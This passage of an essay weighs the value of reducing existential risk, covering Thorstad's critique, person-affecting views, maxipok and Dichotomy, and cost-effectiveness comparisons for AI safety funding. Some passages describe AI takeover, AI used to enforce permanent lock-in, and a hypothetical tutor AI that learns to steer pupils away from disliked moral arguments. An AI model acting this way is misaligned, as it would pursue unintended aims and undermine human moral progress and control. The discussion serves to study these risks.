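
| Risk per century | This century's risk after the cut | Value of the future before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 4v | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 1.8% | 49v | 49.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 499v | 499.1v | 0.1v |

When the risk is high, a 10% cut is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity's expected future is then shorter. The two effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one more century.

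The expected benefit in Bostrom's example is much smaller in this model. A billion people who each live for 100 years make 10⁹ lives per century (v). At a constant risk (r) of 20%, getting through this century is worth v/r, or five billion lives. Cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 lives in expectation, instead of 100 million.

Existential risk still matters a great deal under this result. If a century contains ten billion lives, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a billion of them. Thorstad denies only that the value is so astronomical that even a tiny cut would do more good than almost any other act. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its present level would be worth a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

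Later centuries could be worth more than this one. If humanity spread through space in every direction, for example, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60v if the risk stayed at 20% per century, and about 75 million v if it stayed at 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the argument most when the risk is low. Thorstad points out the odd consequence that people who call existential risk high may be weakening the case that reducing it is astronomically important.

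Reducing one danger also achieves less if others remain. Thorstad examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of cutting the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gives $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad instead assumes that humanity faces a total existential risk of 20% per century and that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. Preventing an AI takeover would also do less good if a pandemic or a war was likely to end civilisation soon afterwards.

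Thorstad also questions the size of the future population. People may not have enough children to keep the population at a billion for a billion years, even if the Earth could support that many. He cites a projection in which at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if birth rates stay low. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk would save an expected 300 lives, even if humanity faced no later risks. Digital minds could make the future population far larger, because someone could program them to multiply.

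### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

To keep both a high estimate of present risk and an astronomical value for reducing it, one has to assume that the risk will soon fall sharply and stay low. *High risk, low reward* calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is approximately

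f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

Here f × r is the chance that the cut saves humanity this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the dangerous centuries that remain. The full formula adds a small term, never larger than v, for value gained during the dangerous period. With a present risk of 20% and a 10% cut, the full formula gives these gains:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
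|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The paper compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

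Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settlements on other planets would make humanity safe soon enough. A few colonists on Mars, for example, would hardly stop a superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. But in the paper he deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests how existential risk might fall. An aligned superintelligence could predict the consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid wars, and counter new biological weapons. Part of the danger from AI may also be temporary. If most of the risk comes from building the first superintelligent systems, rather than recurring every year, the dangerous period could be over within decades.

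The risk could stay high if rival governments each had an aligned superintelligence and used it to design weapons as well as defences. A single system that could stop every war and every dangerous experiment would avoid this problem, but it would need so much power that a mistake in its aims might be impossible to correct. Creating such a system could therefore end the time of perils but itself be an existential catastrophe. Even reducing the risk from 20% to 1% per century would leave it too high to give the future astronomical value in the simple model.

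Superintelligence makes the hypothesis plausible, but far from certain. For the expected value to be large, however, a modest probability is enough. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth

0.10 × 160v + 0.90 × 0.1v ≈ 16v,

and nearly all of this comes from the hopeful scenario. Someone who gives that scenario one chance in 10,000 gets only about 0.12v. The argument for priority therefore depends heavily on how likely lasting safety is, a question on which nobody has much evidence.

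### People who might never exist

In his arithmetic, Bostrom counts the absence of a future happy person as a loss, but on person-affecting views it has little or no weight. Parfit discusses a strict view of this kind in an essay he left unfinished when he died in 2017. On what he calls the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome can't be worse than another if it would be worse for no one.

The principle has consequences that many people would reject. Suppose everyone alive took a pill that made them slightly happier but infertile. Nobody would be worse off, so the principle implies that ending humanity this way would be no worse than letting it continue. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, people tended to judge that creating happy people is good. Still, someone who accepts the principle has a consistent reason to reject Bostrom's calculation.

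A person-affecting view can also change what people should do about AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts such a view and asks when launching superintelligence would increase the life expectancy of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when

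(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure is a poor guide to policy on its own, because it is based on comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and on counting a 4% chance of 1,400 years as better than a certainty of 40.

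Bostrom also considers delays that would give safety research time to make progress. When the initial risk is high, waiting is often best in his model, typically for less than ten years. The drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of everyone alive. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of annihilation by very roughly three-quarters of a percentage point or more.

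The same assumptions make safety research more valuable, if it causes little delay. Lowering the risk of annihilation by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy when 1,400 years are at stake, but only about five months when 40 years are. A person-affecting view can therefore weaken the case for a long pause while strengthening the case for making AI safe.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

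Expected value can also recommend actions that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Bostrom gives the estimate of 10⁵² future lives only a 1% chance of being correct, then considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

(Bostrom gives 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low, but the conclusion is the same.) By this reasoning, such a cut is worth more than saving everyone on Earth. Philosophers call a willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism", and some respond by giving very small probabilities less weight or none.

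Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Suppose 100,000 people can each lower existential risk by one in ten million. Together they would lower it by one percentage point, but if each dismissed their contribution as negligible, none would act.

The objection is weaker against work on AI if the danger is substantial. Carlsmith's later estimate was above 10%, and Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment from AI at 5%. Any one donation or researcher still has only a small chance of making the difference, but the same is true of a single vote in an election.

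A more practical reason to distrust gains of 10⁻²⁰ is that the analysis behind them could be wrong. Bostrom himself warns that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis may be much greater. The same must apply to extremely small benefits. Someone who claims to have lowered existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ could easily have raised it by more through an effect they overlooked. A claim to have lowered it by one in a thousand can also be wrong, but people can at least use evidence to argue about it.

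### Ignorance of long-run effects

Nobody can foresee most of the effects an action will have over centuries. Greaves gives the example of helping somebody across the road. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness", and it threatens any argument that relies on the distant future.

Defenders of existential risk reduction reply that they don't need to predict the distant future in detail. People can identify dangers that exist now, and if the future is likely to be good, preventing its early end is likely to be good too. Thorstad thinks this reply may be too confident, because if earlier calculations overlooked recurring risks, other dangers and falling birth rates, they may have overlooked other important factors.

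Safety work can also backfire. *High risk, low reward* mentions research on deflecting asteroids, which Ord considers unwise because people could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. In AI, a method that makes agents more reliable might prevent accidents but also lead companies to give those agents more power sooner. Because there are specific reasons to expect effects in both directions, they don't simply cancel out, as the unknown effects of crossing a road might.

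The long-term effects of work on lesser harms are also hard to predict. Preventing a small AI accident might save lives, but it might also remove a warning that would have led to better laws. Bostrom suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than for the lives themselves. Ignorance of the distant future is therefore no reason to prioritise lesser harms, unless one counts only effects that people can reasonably foresee.

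### The case from present lives

Counting only people alive today avoids most of these disputes. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in 100,000 saves

8,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 82,000 lives

in expectation. This calculation doesn't depend on how long humanity will last, whether the time of perils will end, or how much unborn people matter.

Shulman and Thornley make a case of this kind to the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, relying mainly on Ord's estimates. The combined risk is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying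 in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a programme of AI safety research, pandemic prevention and nuclear arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Governments give less weight to later benefits, so Shulman and Thornley discount this figure by 7% a year for ten years, to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the programme would cost.

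The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number in the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that look just like ours as far as anyone can tell, and asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They think it would, and consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. This is a judgement, and if the programme would help in only one world in ten thousand, it costs too much.

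Shulman and Thornley's argument also has a political purpose. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on anything slightly dangerous, and voters would not accept this. They believe that a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, since the most effective measures already pass that test and further spending would achieve less and less.

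### Probability and cost

If only present lives count, existential risk has no automatic priority, and each proposal should be judged by its cost per life saved. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets can prevent one death from malaria. The table shows the most that a reduction in extinction risk could cost and still save lives as cheaply as bed nets.

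| Cut in extinction risk | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $41 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $410 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $4.1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.2 | $41,000 |

By this standard, the $400 billion programme looks less impressive. If it lowers the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is excellent value for a government that would pay $7 million to save one citizen, but a donor could save lives for much less by buying bed nets. The AI part of the programme might do better, because Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost at most $10 billion. If that part alone achieved the full 0.1-point reduction, it would save lives for $2,000 each.

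Preventing a lesser alignment failure can also take priority. Suppose $5 million worth of independent alarms would remove a 50% chance of the disaster at the pesticide plant. They would save 2,000 lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. A $1 billion research programme that cut extinction risk by one in 100,000 would save lives at about $12,200 each, so the alarms would be the better choice. If the research cost only $100 million, it would save lives at about $1,220 each and be the better choice.

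In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds a similar dependence on probability and cost in a model that gives no weight to future generations. US policymakers typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In the paper's main example, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of output every year.

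If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend in the same example is zero. Jones ran the model ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Counting only present lives also reverses Parfit's judgement about the two wars. A catastrophe that kills 99% of people is then 99% as bad as extinction, even if the survivors rebuild everything, so the distinction between existential and non-existential catastrophes loses most of its importance. For example, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority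 for someone counting present lives than for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival.

Refuges, by contrast, would save very few of the people now alive but might save the whole future, because a small group could survive a catastrophe in them and later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should pay for refuges only as far as citizens are willing to contribute for the sake of future generations. An average contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

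## The objection that outcomes do not fall into two groups

Longtermists hold that effects on the long-term future are among the most important features of what we do now. They can still reject maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (January 2026), argues that people can also make the whole future somewhat better or worse, and that maxipok leaves such changes out. Leaving them out would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, whatever we do. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that futures divide this way, and they think it is probably false.

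### Two parts of an action's value

To see what maxipok leaves out, compare an action x with a baseline action b, such as wasting the time or money one could have used. P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs if people choose x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they choose x and no catastrophe occurs. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If the future is worth 0 after an existential catastrophe, its expected value is P_x K_x with the action and P_b K_b without it. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b splits the difference in two:

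P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first part, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi apply this to a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without such a government is worth 100, the impacts are

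existential: (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

trajectory: 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5

total: +1 − 5 = −4.

Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government because it lowers existential risk, but the world would be better off without it. If the risk were 20% instead of 1%, the existential impact would be +20 and the government would be well worth having. The two options would be equally good at a risk of 5%.

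The formula assigns the same value to all existential catastrophes, so replacing a future of vast suffering with a painless extinction does not count as an improvement. The exact split is also partly a convention. If one values the extra chance of survival at 95 instead of 100, the two parts become +0.95 and −4.95, but the total is still −4.

### What Dichotomy has to claim

In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom wrote that his concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He conceded that it will be "a less useful tool" if many plausible scenarios "vary continuously" in how good they are.

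Dichotomy is the claim that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or very high, and that nothing people do can produce a result in between. Suppose every possible future is worth either 0 to 1 points or 99 to 100. Improving a future within its group adds at most 1 point, whereas cutting existential risk from 20% to 10% adds about 10 points in expectation. Maxipok then works well if people can change the risk by a meaningful amount. If they could only cut it from 20% to 19.9%, they would gain about 0.1 points, and improvements within a group might be worth more.

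Dichotomy looks implausible at first, because someone who became the permanent dictator of the world could want anything from the best possible future to the worst, and could presumably bring about most outcomes in between. But three serious arguments support it.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90% of it.

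Growing wealth might have this effect even if most people care only slightly about doing good. People soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but they can always do more good. For example, let someone's satisfaction be

100 × ln(x) + y,

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. One more unit spent on themselves adds about 100/x, and one more unit spent on doing good always adds 1. They therefore spend 100 units on themselves and everything else on doing good. With 200 units of wealth they give away half, and with a million they give away 99.99%.

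But some selfish desires have no natural limit either, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Competition has a similar effect, because if many people each want to be the richest person in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their fortunes on moral goals may also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their god.

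More time to think might correct such mistakes, but only for people who want to correct them. An immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care, or might even avoid hearing moral arguments if he expected them to persuade him. Convergence therefore requires people to want to do what is right even when it conflicts with their present aims, and surviving for a long time does not guarantee that they will.

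### An upper limit on value

The second argument is that a near-best future may be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, with no war and almost no suffering. They would not trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If extinction is worth 0, this refusal shows only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best future. Still, many people would find it hard to believe that such a world lacked most of what matters.

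One way to cap value is to add up everyone's wellbeing and apply a function that levels off. With the function 100 × tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing, totals of 1, 2 and 3 are worth about 76, 96 and 99.5, and no total can be worth more than 100. Any civilisation that reached a total of 2 would be close to the maximum value, however much more wellbeing it could have produced.

A bounded view supports Dichotomy only if its ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but not so low that we are near it already, because then we would gain little by surviving. The wellbeing of ancient societies and distant aliens would also count towards the total. If aliens already supplied a total of 3, humanity could add at most half a point. And if humanity can change a vast total only very slightly, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight, so a bounded view would rank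 our options much as an unbounded one would.

A worse difficulty is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad, even if ten times as many happy people is not ten times as good. Bad futures would then spread along a long scale instead of forming a group near zero. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one common-sense utopia is almost as good as things can get, but torment in every system counts in full, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of the worst future could then make humanity's survival bad on average. Someone who accepted that would have a reason to promote extinction, so this argument doesn't support maxipok.

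### The best uses of resources

Even if value has no ceiling, the best things people could make might be far better than everything else. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be a computer running the most intense pleasure possible. If valorium were far better than everything else, a civilisation that made anything else would be nearly worthless compared with one that made valorium. They suggest that this argument works only if other beneficial uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as good.

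Some evidence supports such extremes. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If we take him literally and read "a few" as five, that bliss was about 60 million times as good as ordinary life. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Suppose also that someone could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years of feeling nothing good or bad. The three days would be the better choice only if the best possible experience were about 1,200 times as good as those moments. Few people would be sure that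 it is, though they may simply be unable to imagine it, since we did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

It is also a mistake to argue that because almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, almost all likely futures are too. Almost no arrangements of matter are working cars, but car factories reliably produce them. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this third argument, but think it doesn't establish Dichotomy even if its premise is true.

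### Divided resources and uncertain theories

The main argument for this objection is that different groups may divide space between them. Defending a star system might be much easier than conquering one, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first division of space could then last indefinitely, with each group using its territory as it liked.

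Suppose a group that makes valorium controls 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit. If a future full of valorium is worth 100 points, this one is worth about 30. If the chance of survival is 90%, raising the group's share from 30% to 31% adds about 0.9 points of expected value, while raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% adds 0.3. The small change in the group's share of resources is worth three times as much as the small change in existential risk.

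This objection is weaker if thousands of groups hold territory instead of two or three. Good and bad territories might then average out to a similar total in every surviving future, which would restore something like Dichotomy. The average could still shift if something influenced all the groups in the same direction, as reliance on similar AI systems might.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that every future is worth either 0 or 100, and 50% likely that the values of futures are spread evenly from 0 to 100. They should then think it 40% likely that the future's value is between 10 and 90. A defender might answer that people should act as if Dichotomy were true because more would be at stake if it were. But the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories, so the most far-fetched one would determine what people should do. A 10% chance that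 valorium is 1,000 times as good as other things adds 100 to its expected value, a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times as good adds 1,000, and a 0.1% chance that it is ten billion times as good adds ten million.

If Dichotomy is false, there may be more to gain from improving the future than from securing it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, but that the surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, removing the risk would add 0.20 × 10 = 2 points of expected value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.80 × 90 = 72 points, or 36 times as much. But nobody knows how to gain most of those 72 points. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he concludes only that the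 two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". Raising the surviving future's value from 10 to 12.5 points would add as much expected value as ending existential risk this century, but would not necessarily be easier.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

A single case like the world government can refute a universal principle but not a rule of thumb, which only has to work better than the alternatives. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi replaced Bostrom's rule with a much stronger claim. In their version, any action that is near-best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the article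 is open about this substitution, but doubts that he would have accepted the stronger claim even when he broadly supported maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance on finding better actions.

He also defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most of the things that could become permanent and predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes. He accepts that there could be exceptions. For example, two civilisations might split the universe evenly and only one of them use its half well.

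The weaker claim could be enough for most purposes. Suppose the future could go permanently wrong in ten equally likely ways, nine of which would destroy 95% of its value and one of which would destroy 20%. The nine would account for about 98% of the expected loss, so someone who ignored the tenth would miss very little. If instead three destroyed 95% and seven destroyed 20%, the seven would account for about a third of the expected loss. Nobody has a reliable list from which to work out the real proportions. The complaint about substitution therefore seems a fair defence of Bostrom, but it doesn't show that people who follow his rule today would miss only a little.

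### Whether smaller changes last

Another defence of maxipok doesn't depend on Dichotomy. Empires fall and moral fashions change, so perhaps the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) replies that history could settle after a long period of change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. History has kept changing partly because rulers die, can't fully control what the next generation believes, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. Advanced AI could remove all three obstacles. An AI could be given the task of enforcing a constitution, and its successors could be checked periodically against a stored copy of the original. This would be like asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant instead of relying on judges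 to interpret it. Rulers could also live indefinitely as software, or design citizens who would never want to rebel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could make sure its AI supporters were loyal, which it can never do with human supporters.

These technologies don't have to exist when a regime first takes power. A government secure for ten years might use them to become secure for another twenty, then another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of failing at each step stayed at 10%, a regime would have a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. If the chance started at 10% and halved after each success, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore depends on whether power becomes easier to keep, as it might if new technology and rival states stopped posing unexpected threats.

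The washing-out defence would also undermine the long-run case for preventing an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is good in the long run only if the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours, and someone who can make that judgement can't dismiss every comparison between human-led futures as hopeless. Even extinction may not leave an empty world. Forethought puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at around 50%. The chance that nobody replaces us is then at most about 50% × 50% = 25%.

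However, an effect counts against maxipok only if it is predictably good or bad as well as lasting. We can more easily see how a constitution might survive for a million years than know whether people living under it would be better off with a different one. MacAskill and Assadi think lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but their judgement concerns technology that doesn't yet exist.

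### A permanent but partial alignment failure

Most discussions of AI and lock-in are about dictators or AIs that seize power. An alignment failure could also make the future permanently worse while people remain in control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that if AI systems don't keep updating their understanding of society's values, they could perpetuate the defects in today's values.

Suppose most of the world's schools adopt an AI tutor. Its developers want it to help pupils question widely held opinions, but they train it on parents' ratings, and it learns to steer pupils away from moral arguments their parents dislike. The tutor obeys instructions, and its developers could retrain it at any time. But the next generation of developers and officials grow up with it and see nothing wrong, so they build its successors to teach the same way. Moral progress stops, and the future is 5%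 less valuable than it would have been.

This is misalignment, because the tutor pursues an aim its designers did not intend. It isn't a loss of control, nobody dies, and the economy may do very well, so none of the scales based on deaths or financial damage would record it. It isn't existential either, since a loss of 5% is far below a threshold of α = 50%. Yet with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 100, its trajectory impact is

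0.80 × (95 − 100) = −4,

which is as bad as a rise of four percentage points in existential risk.

A lasting fault that removes 5% of the future's value can be far worse than a disaster that kills a million people but leaves no lasting effects. Even with a 20% risk of extinction per century, the future is worth four centuries in Thorstad's simple model. At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion lives, and losing 5% of that value is equivalent to losing two billion lives. The table shows how the comparison changes if people might notice the fault and correct it before it did much harm.

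| Chance that nobody ever corrects the tutor | Expected loss, in equivalent lives | Compared with a disaster that kills a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 billion | 2,000 times as bad |
| 1% | 20 million | 20 times as bad |
| 0.01% | 200,000 | One-fifth as bad |

These figures assume that freezing people's values would make the future worse. But values can also deteriorate, and freezing them might prevent that. If there were a 55% chance that freezing them reduced the future's value by 5% and a 45% chance that it increased that value by 5%, the expected loss would be only 0.5%. The tutor would then do harm equivalent to at most a quarter of a billion deaths instead of two billion, and much less if people were likely to correct it.

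Someone who counts only people now alive would reverse the ranking. The disaster kills a million people, whereas the tutor does little harm to anyone living today, and many parents would be pleased with it.

MacAskill and Assadi would focus on "grand challenges" instead of existential risk. They define these as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Even a 2% chance of the original 5% loss would meet this standard. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* adds that reducing existential risk remains as valuable in absolute terms as before.

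They also suggest making important commitments expire unless people renew them. For example, a school system could license the tutor for ten years at a time. But this would help only if some of the people deciding on renewal had learned to question the tutor's teaching, so it would be worth keeping some schools that never used it.

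## Dividing effort between existential and lesser failures

A donor with $50 million to spend on AI safety needs to know what the money would change, not just which danger is greatest. A takeover may be the worst thing AI could do, but extra money would do little to prevent one if nobody knew how, or if other donors had already funded the best ideas.

### Neglectedness and tractability

Holden Karnofsky, who was then looking for promising causes for the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the usual framework for this decision around 2013, according to *ITN framework*. Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula the following year. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers charity estimates the good that an extra dollar would do as

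scale × tractability × neglectedness.

Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling current effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which an extra dollar would increase current spending, so it is highest where people spend least.

For example, let preventing an AI takeover be worth a million units of good, and preventing AI errors in hospitals only 10,000. If people already spend $1 billion a year on takeover, and doubling that would solve 0.1% of the problem, an extra $1 million achieves

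1,000,000 × 0.001 × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 unit.

If they spend only $10 million a year on hospital errors, and doubling that would solve 10% of the problem, the same $1 million achieves

10,000 × 0.10 × (1 ÷ 10) = 100 units.

The smaller problem is the better choice by a factor of 100. But if people were spending only $50 million a year on takeover, and doubling that spending would solve 2% of the problem, an extra $1 million there would achieve 400 units, and takeover would be the better choice.

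Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that each doubling of effort usually solves about the same amount of a problem, so an extra dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimates that people spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. If they now spend ten times as much, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good, unless researchers have found better uses for it. They may have, because they can now study agents that break into other companies' computers, which didn't exist in 2020.

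*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. People sometimes neglect a problem because they can't do much about it. Returns can also increase instead of diminishing. A system for sharing reports of AI incidents, for instance, may be nearly useless until most developers join, so the last dollar could achieve more than the first.

The estimate of scale also depends on a value judgement. 80,000 Hours gives a 0.1% cut in extinction risk the same score as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, which it compares to curing cancer. It calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain and says people with different values can use their own.

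Finally, the result depends on how broadly one defines the problem. "Stopping coding agents from deleting databases" will look more promising than "preventing everyday AI failures", because it covers only a part that people know how to fix. Comparing particular projects is therefore safer than comparing existential and lesser failures as categories.

### Three projects

Three hypothetical projects cost $50 million each. A control project studies how to stop a superintelligence from seizing power, and removes one ten-thousandth of whatever risk of takeover there is. A hospital project adds checks to AI systems that prescribe drugs, and saves 10,000 lives. At $5,000 per life, it is as cost-effective as bed nets. A monitoring project builds software that detects when an AI agent ignores its instructions. It is half as effective against takeover as the control project, but it also saves 8,000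 lives in hospitals.

To keep the comparison simple, count only people now alive, round their number to eight billion, and assume that a takeover would kill them all. If the probability of a takeover is p, the control project saves

8,000,000,000 × p ÷ 10,000 = 800,000p

lives in expectation, and the monitoring project saves 400,000p + 8,000.

| Probability of takeover | Control project | Hospital project | Monitoring project | Best choice |
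|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 10,000 | 8,400 | Hospital |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Hospital or monitoring |
| 1% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | Monitoring |
| 2% | 16,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | Monitoring or control |
| 10% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 48,000 | Control |

The best choice changes at probabilities of 0.5% and 2%. If the monitoring project didn't exist, it would change only once, at 1.25%.

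People argue a great deal about the probability of a takeover, but the effectiveness of the research matters just as much and is probably harder to estimate. If both projects were ten times less effective against takeover, the best choice would change at takeover probabilities of 5% and 20%, so someone who put the probability at 10% should fund the monitoring project instead of the control project. Counting future generations lowers the thresholds. If a takeover would destroy 40 billion lives instead of eight billion, the original thresholds fall to 0.1% and 0.4%.

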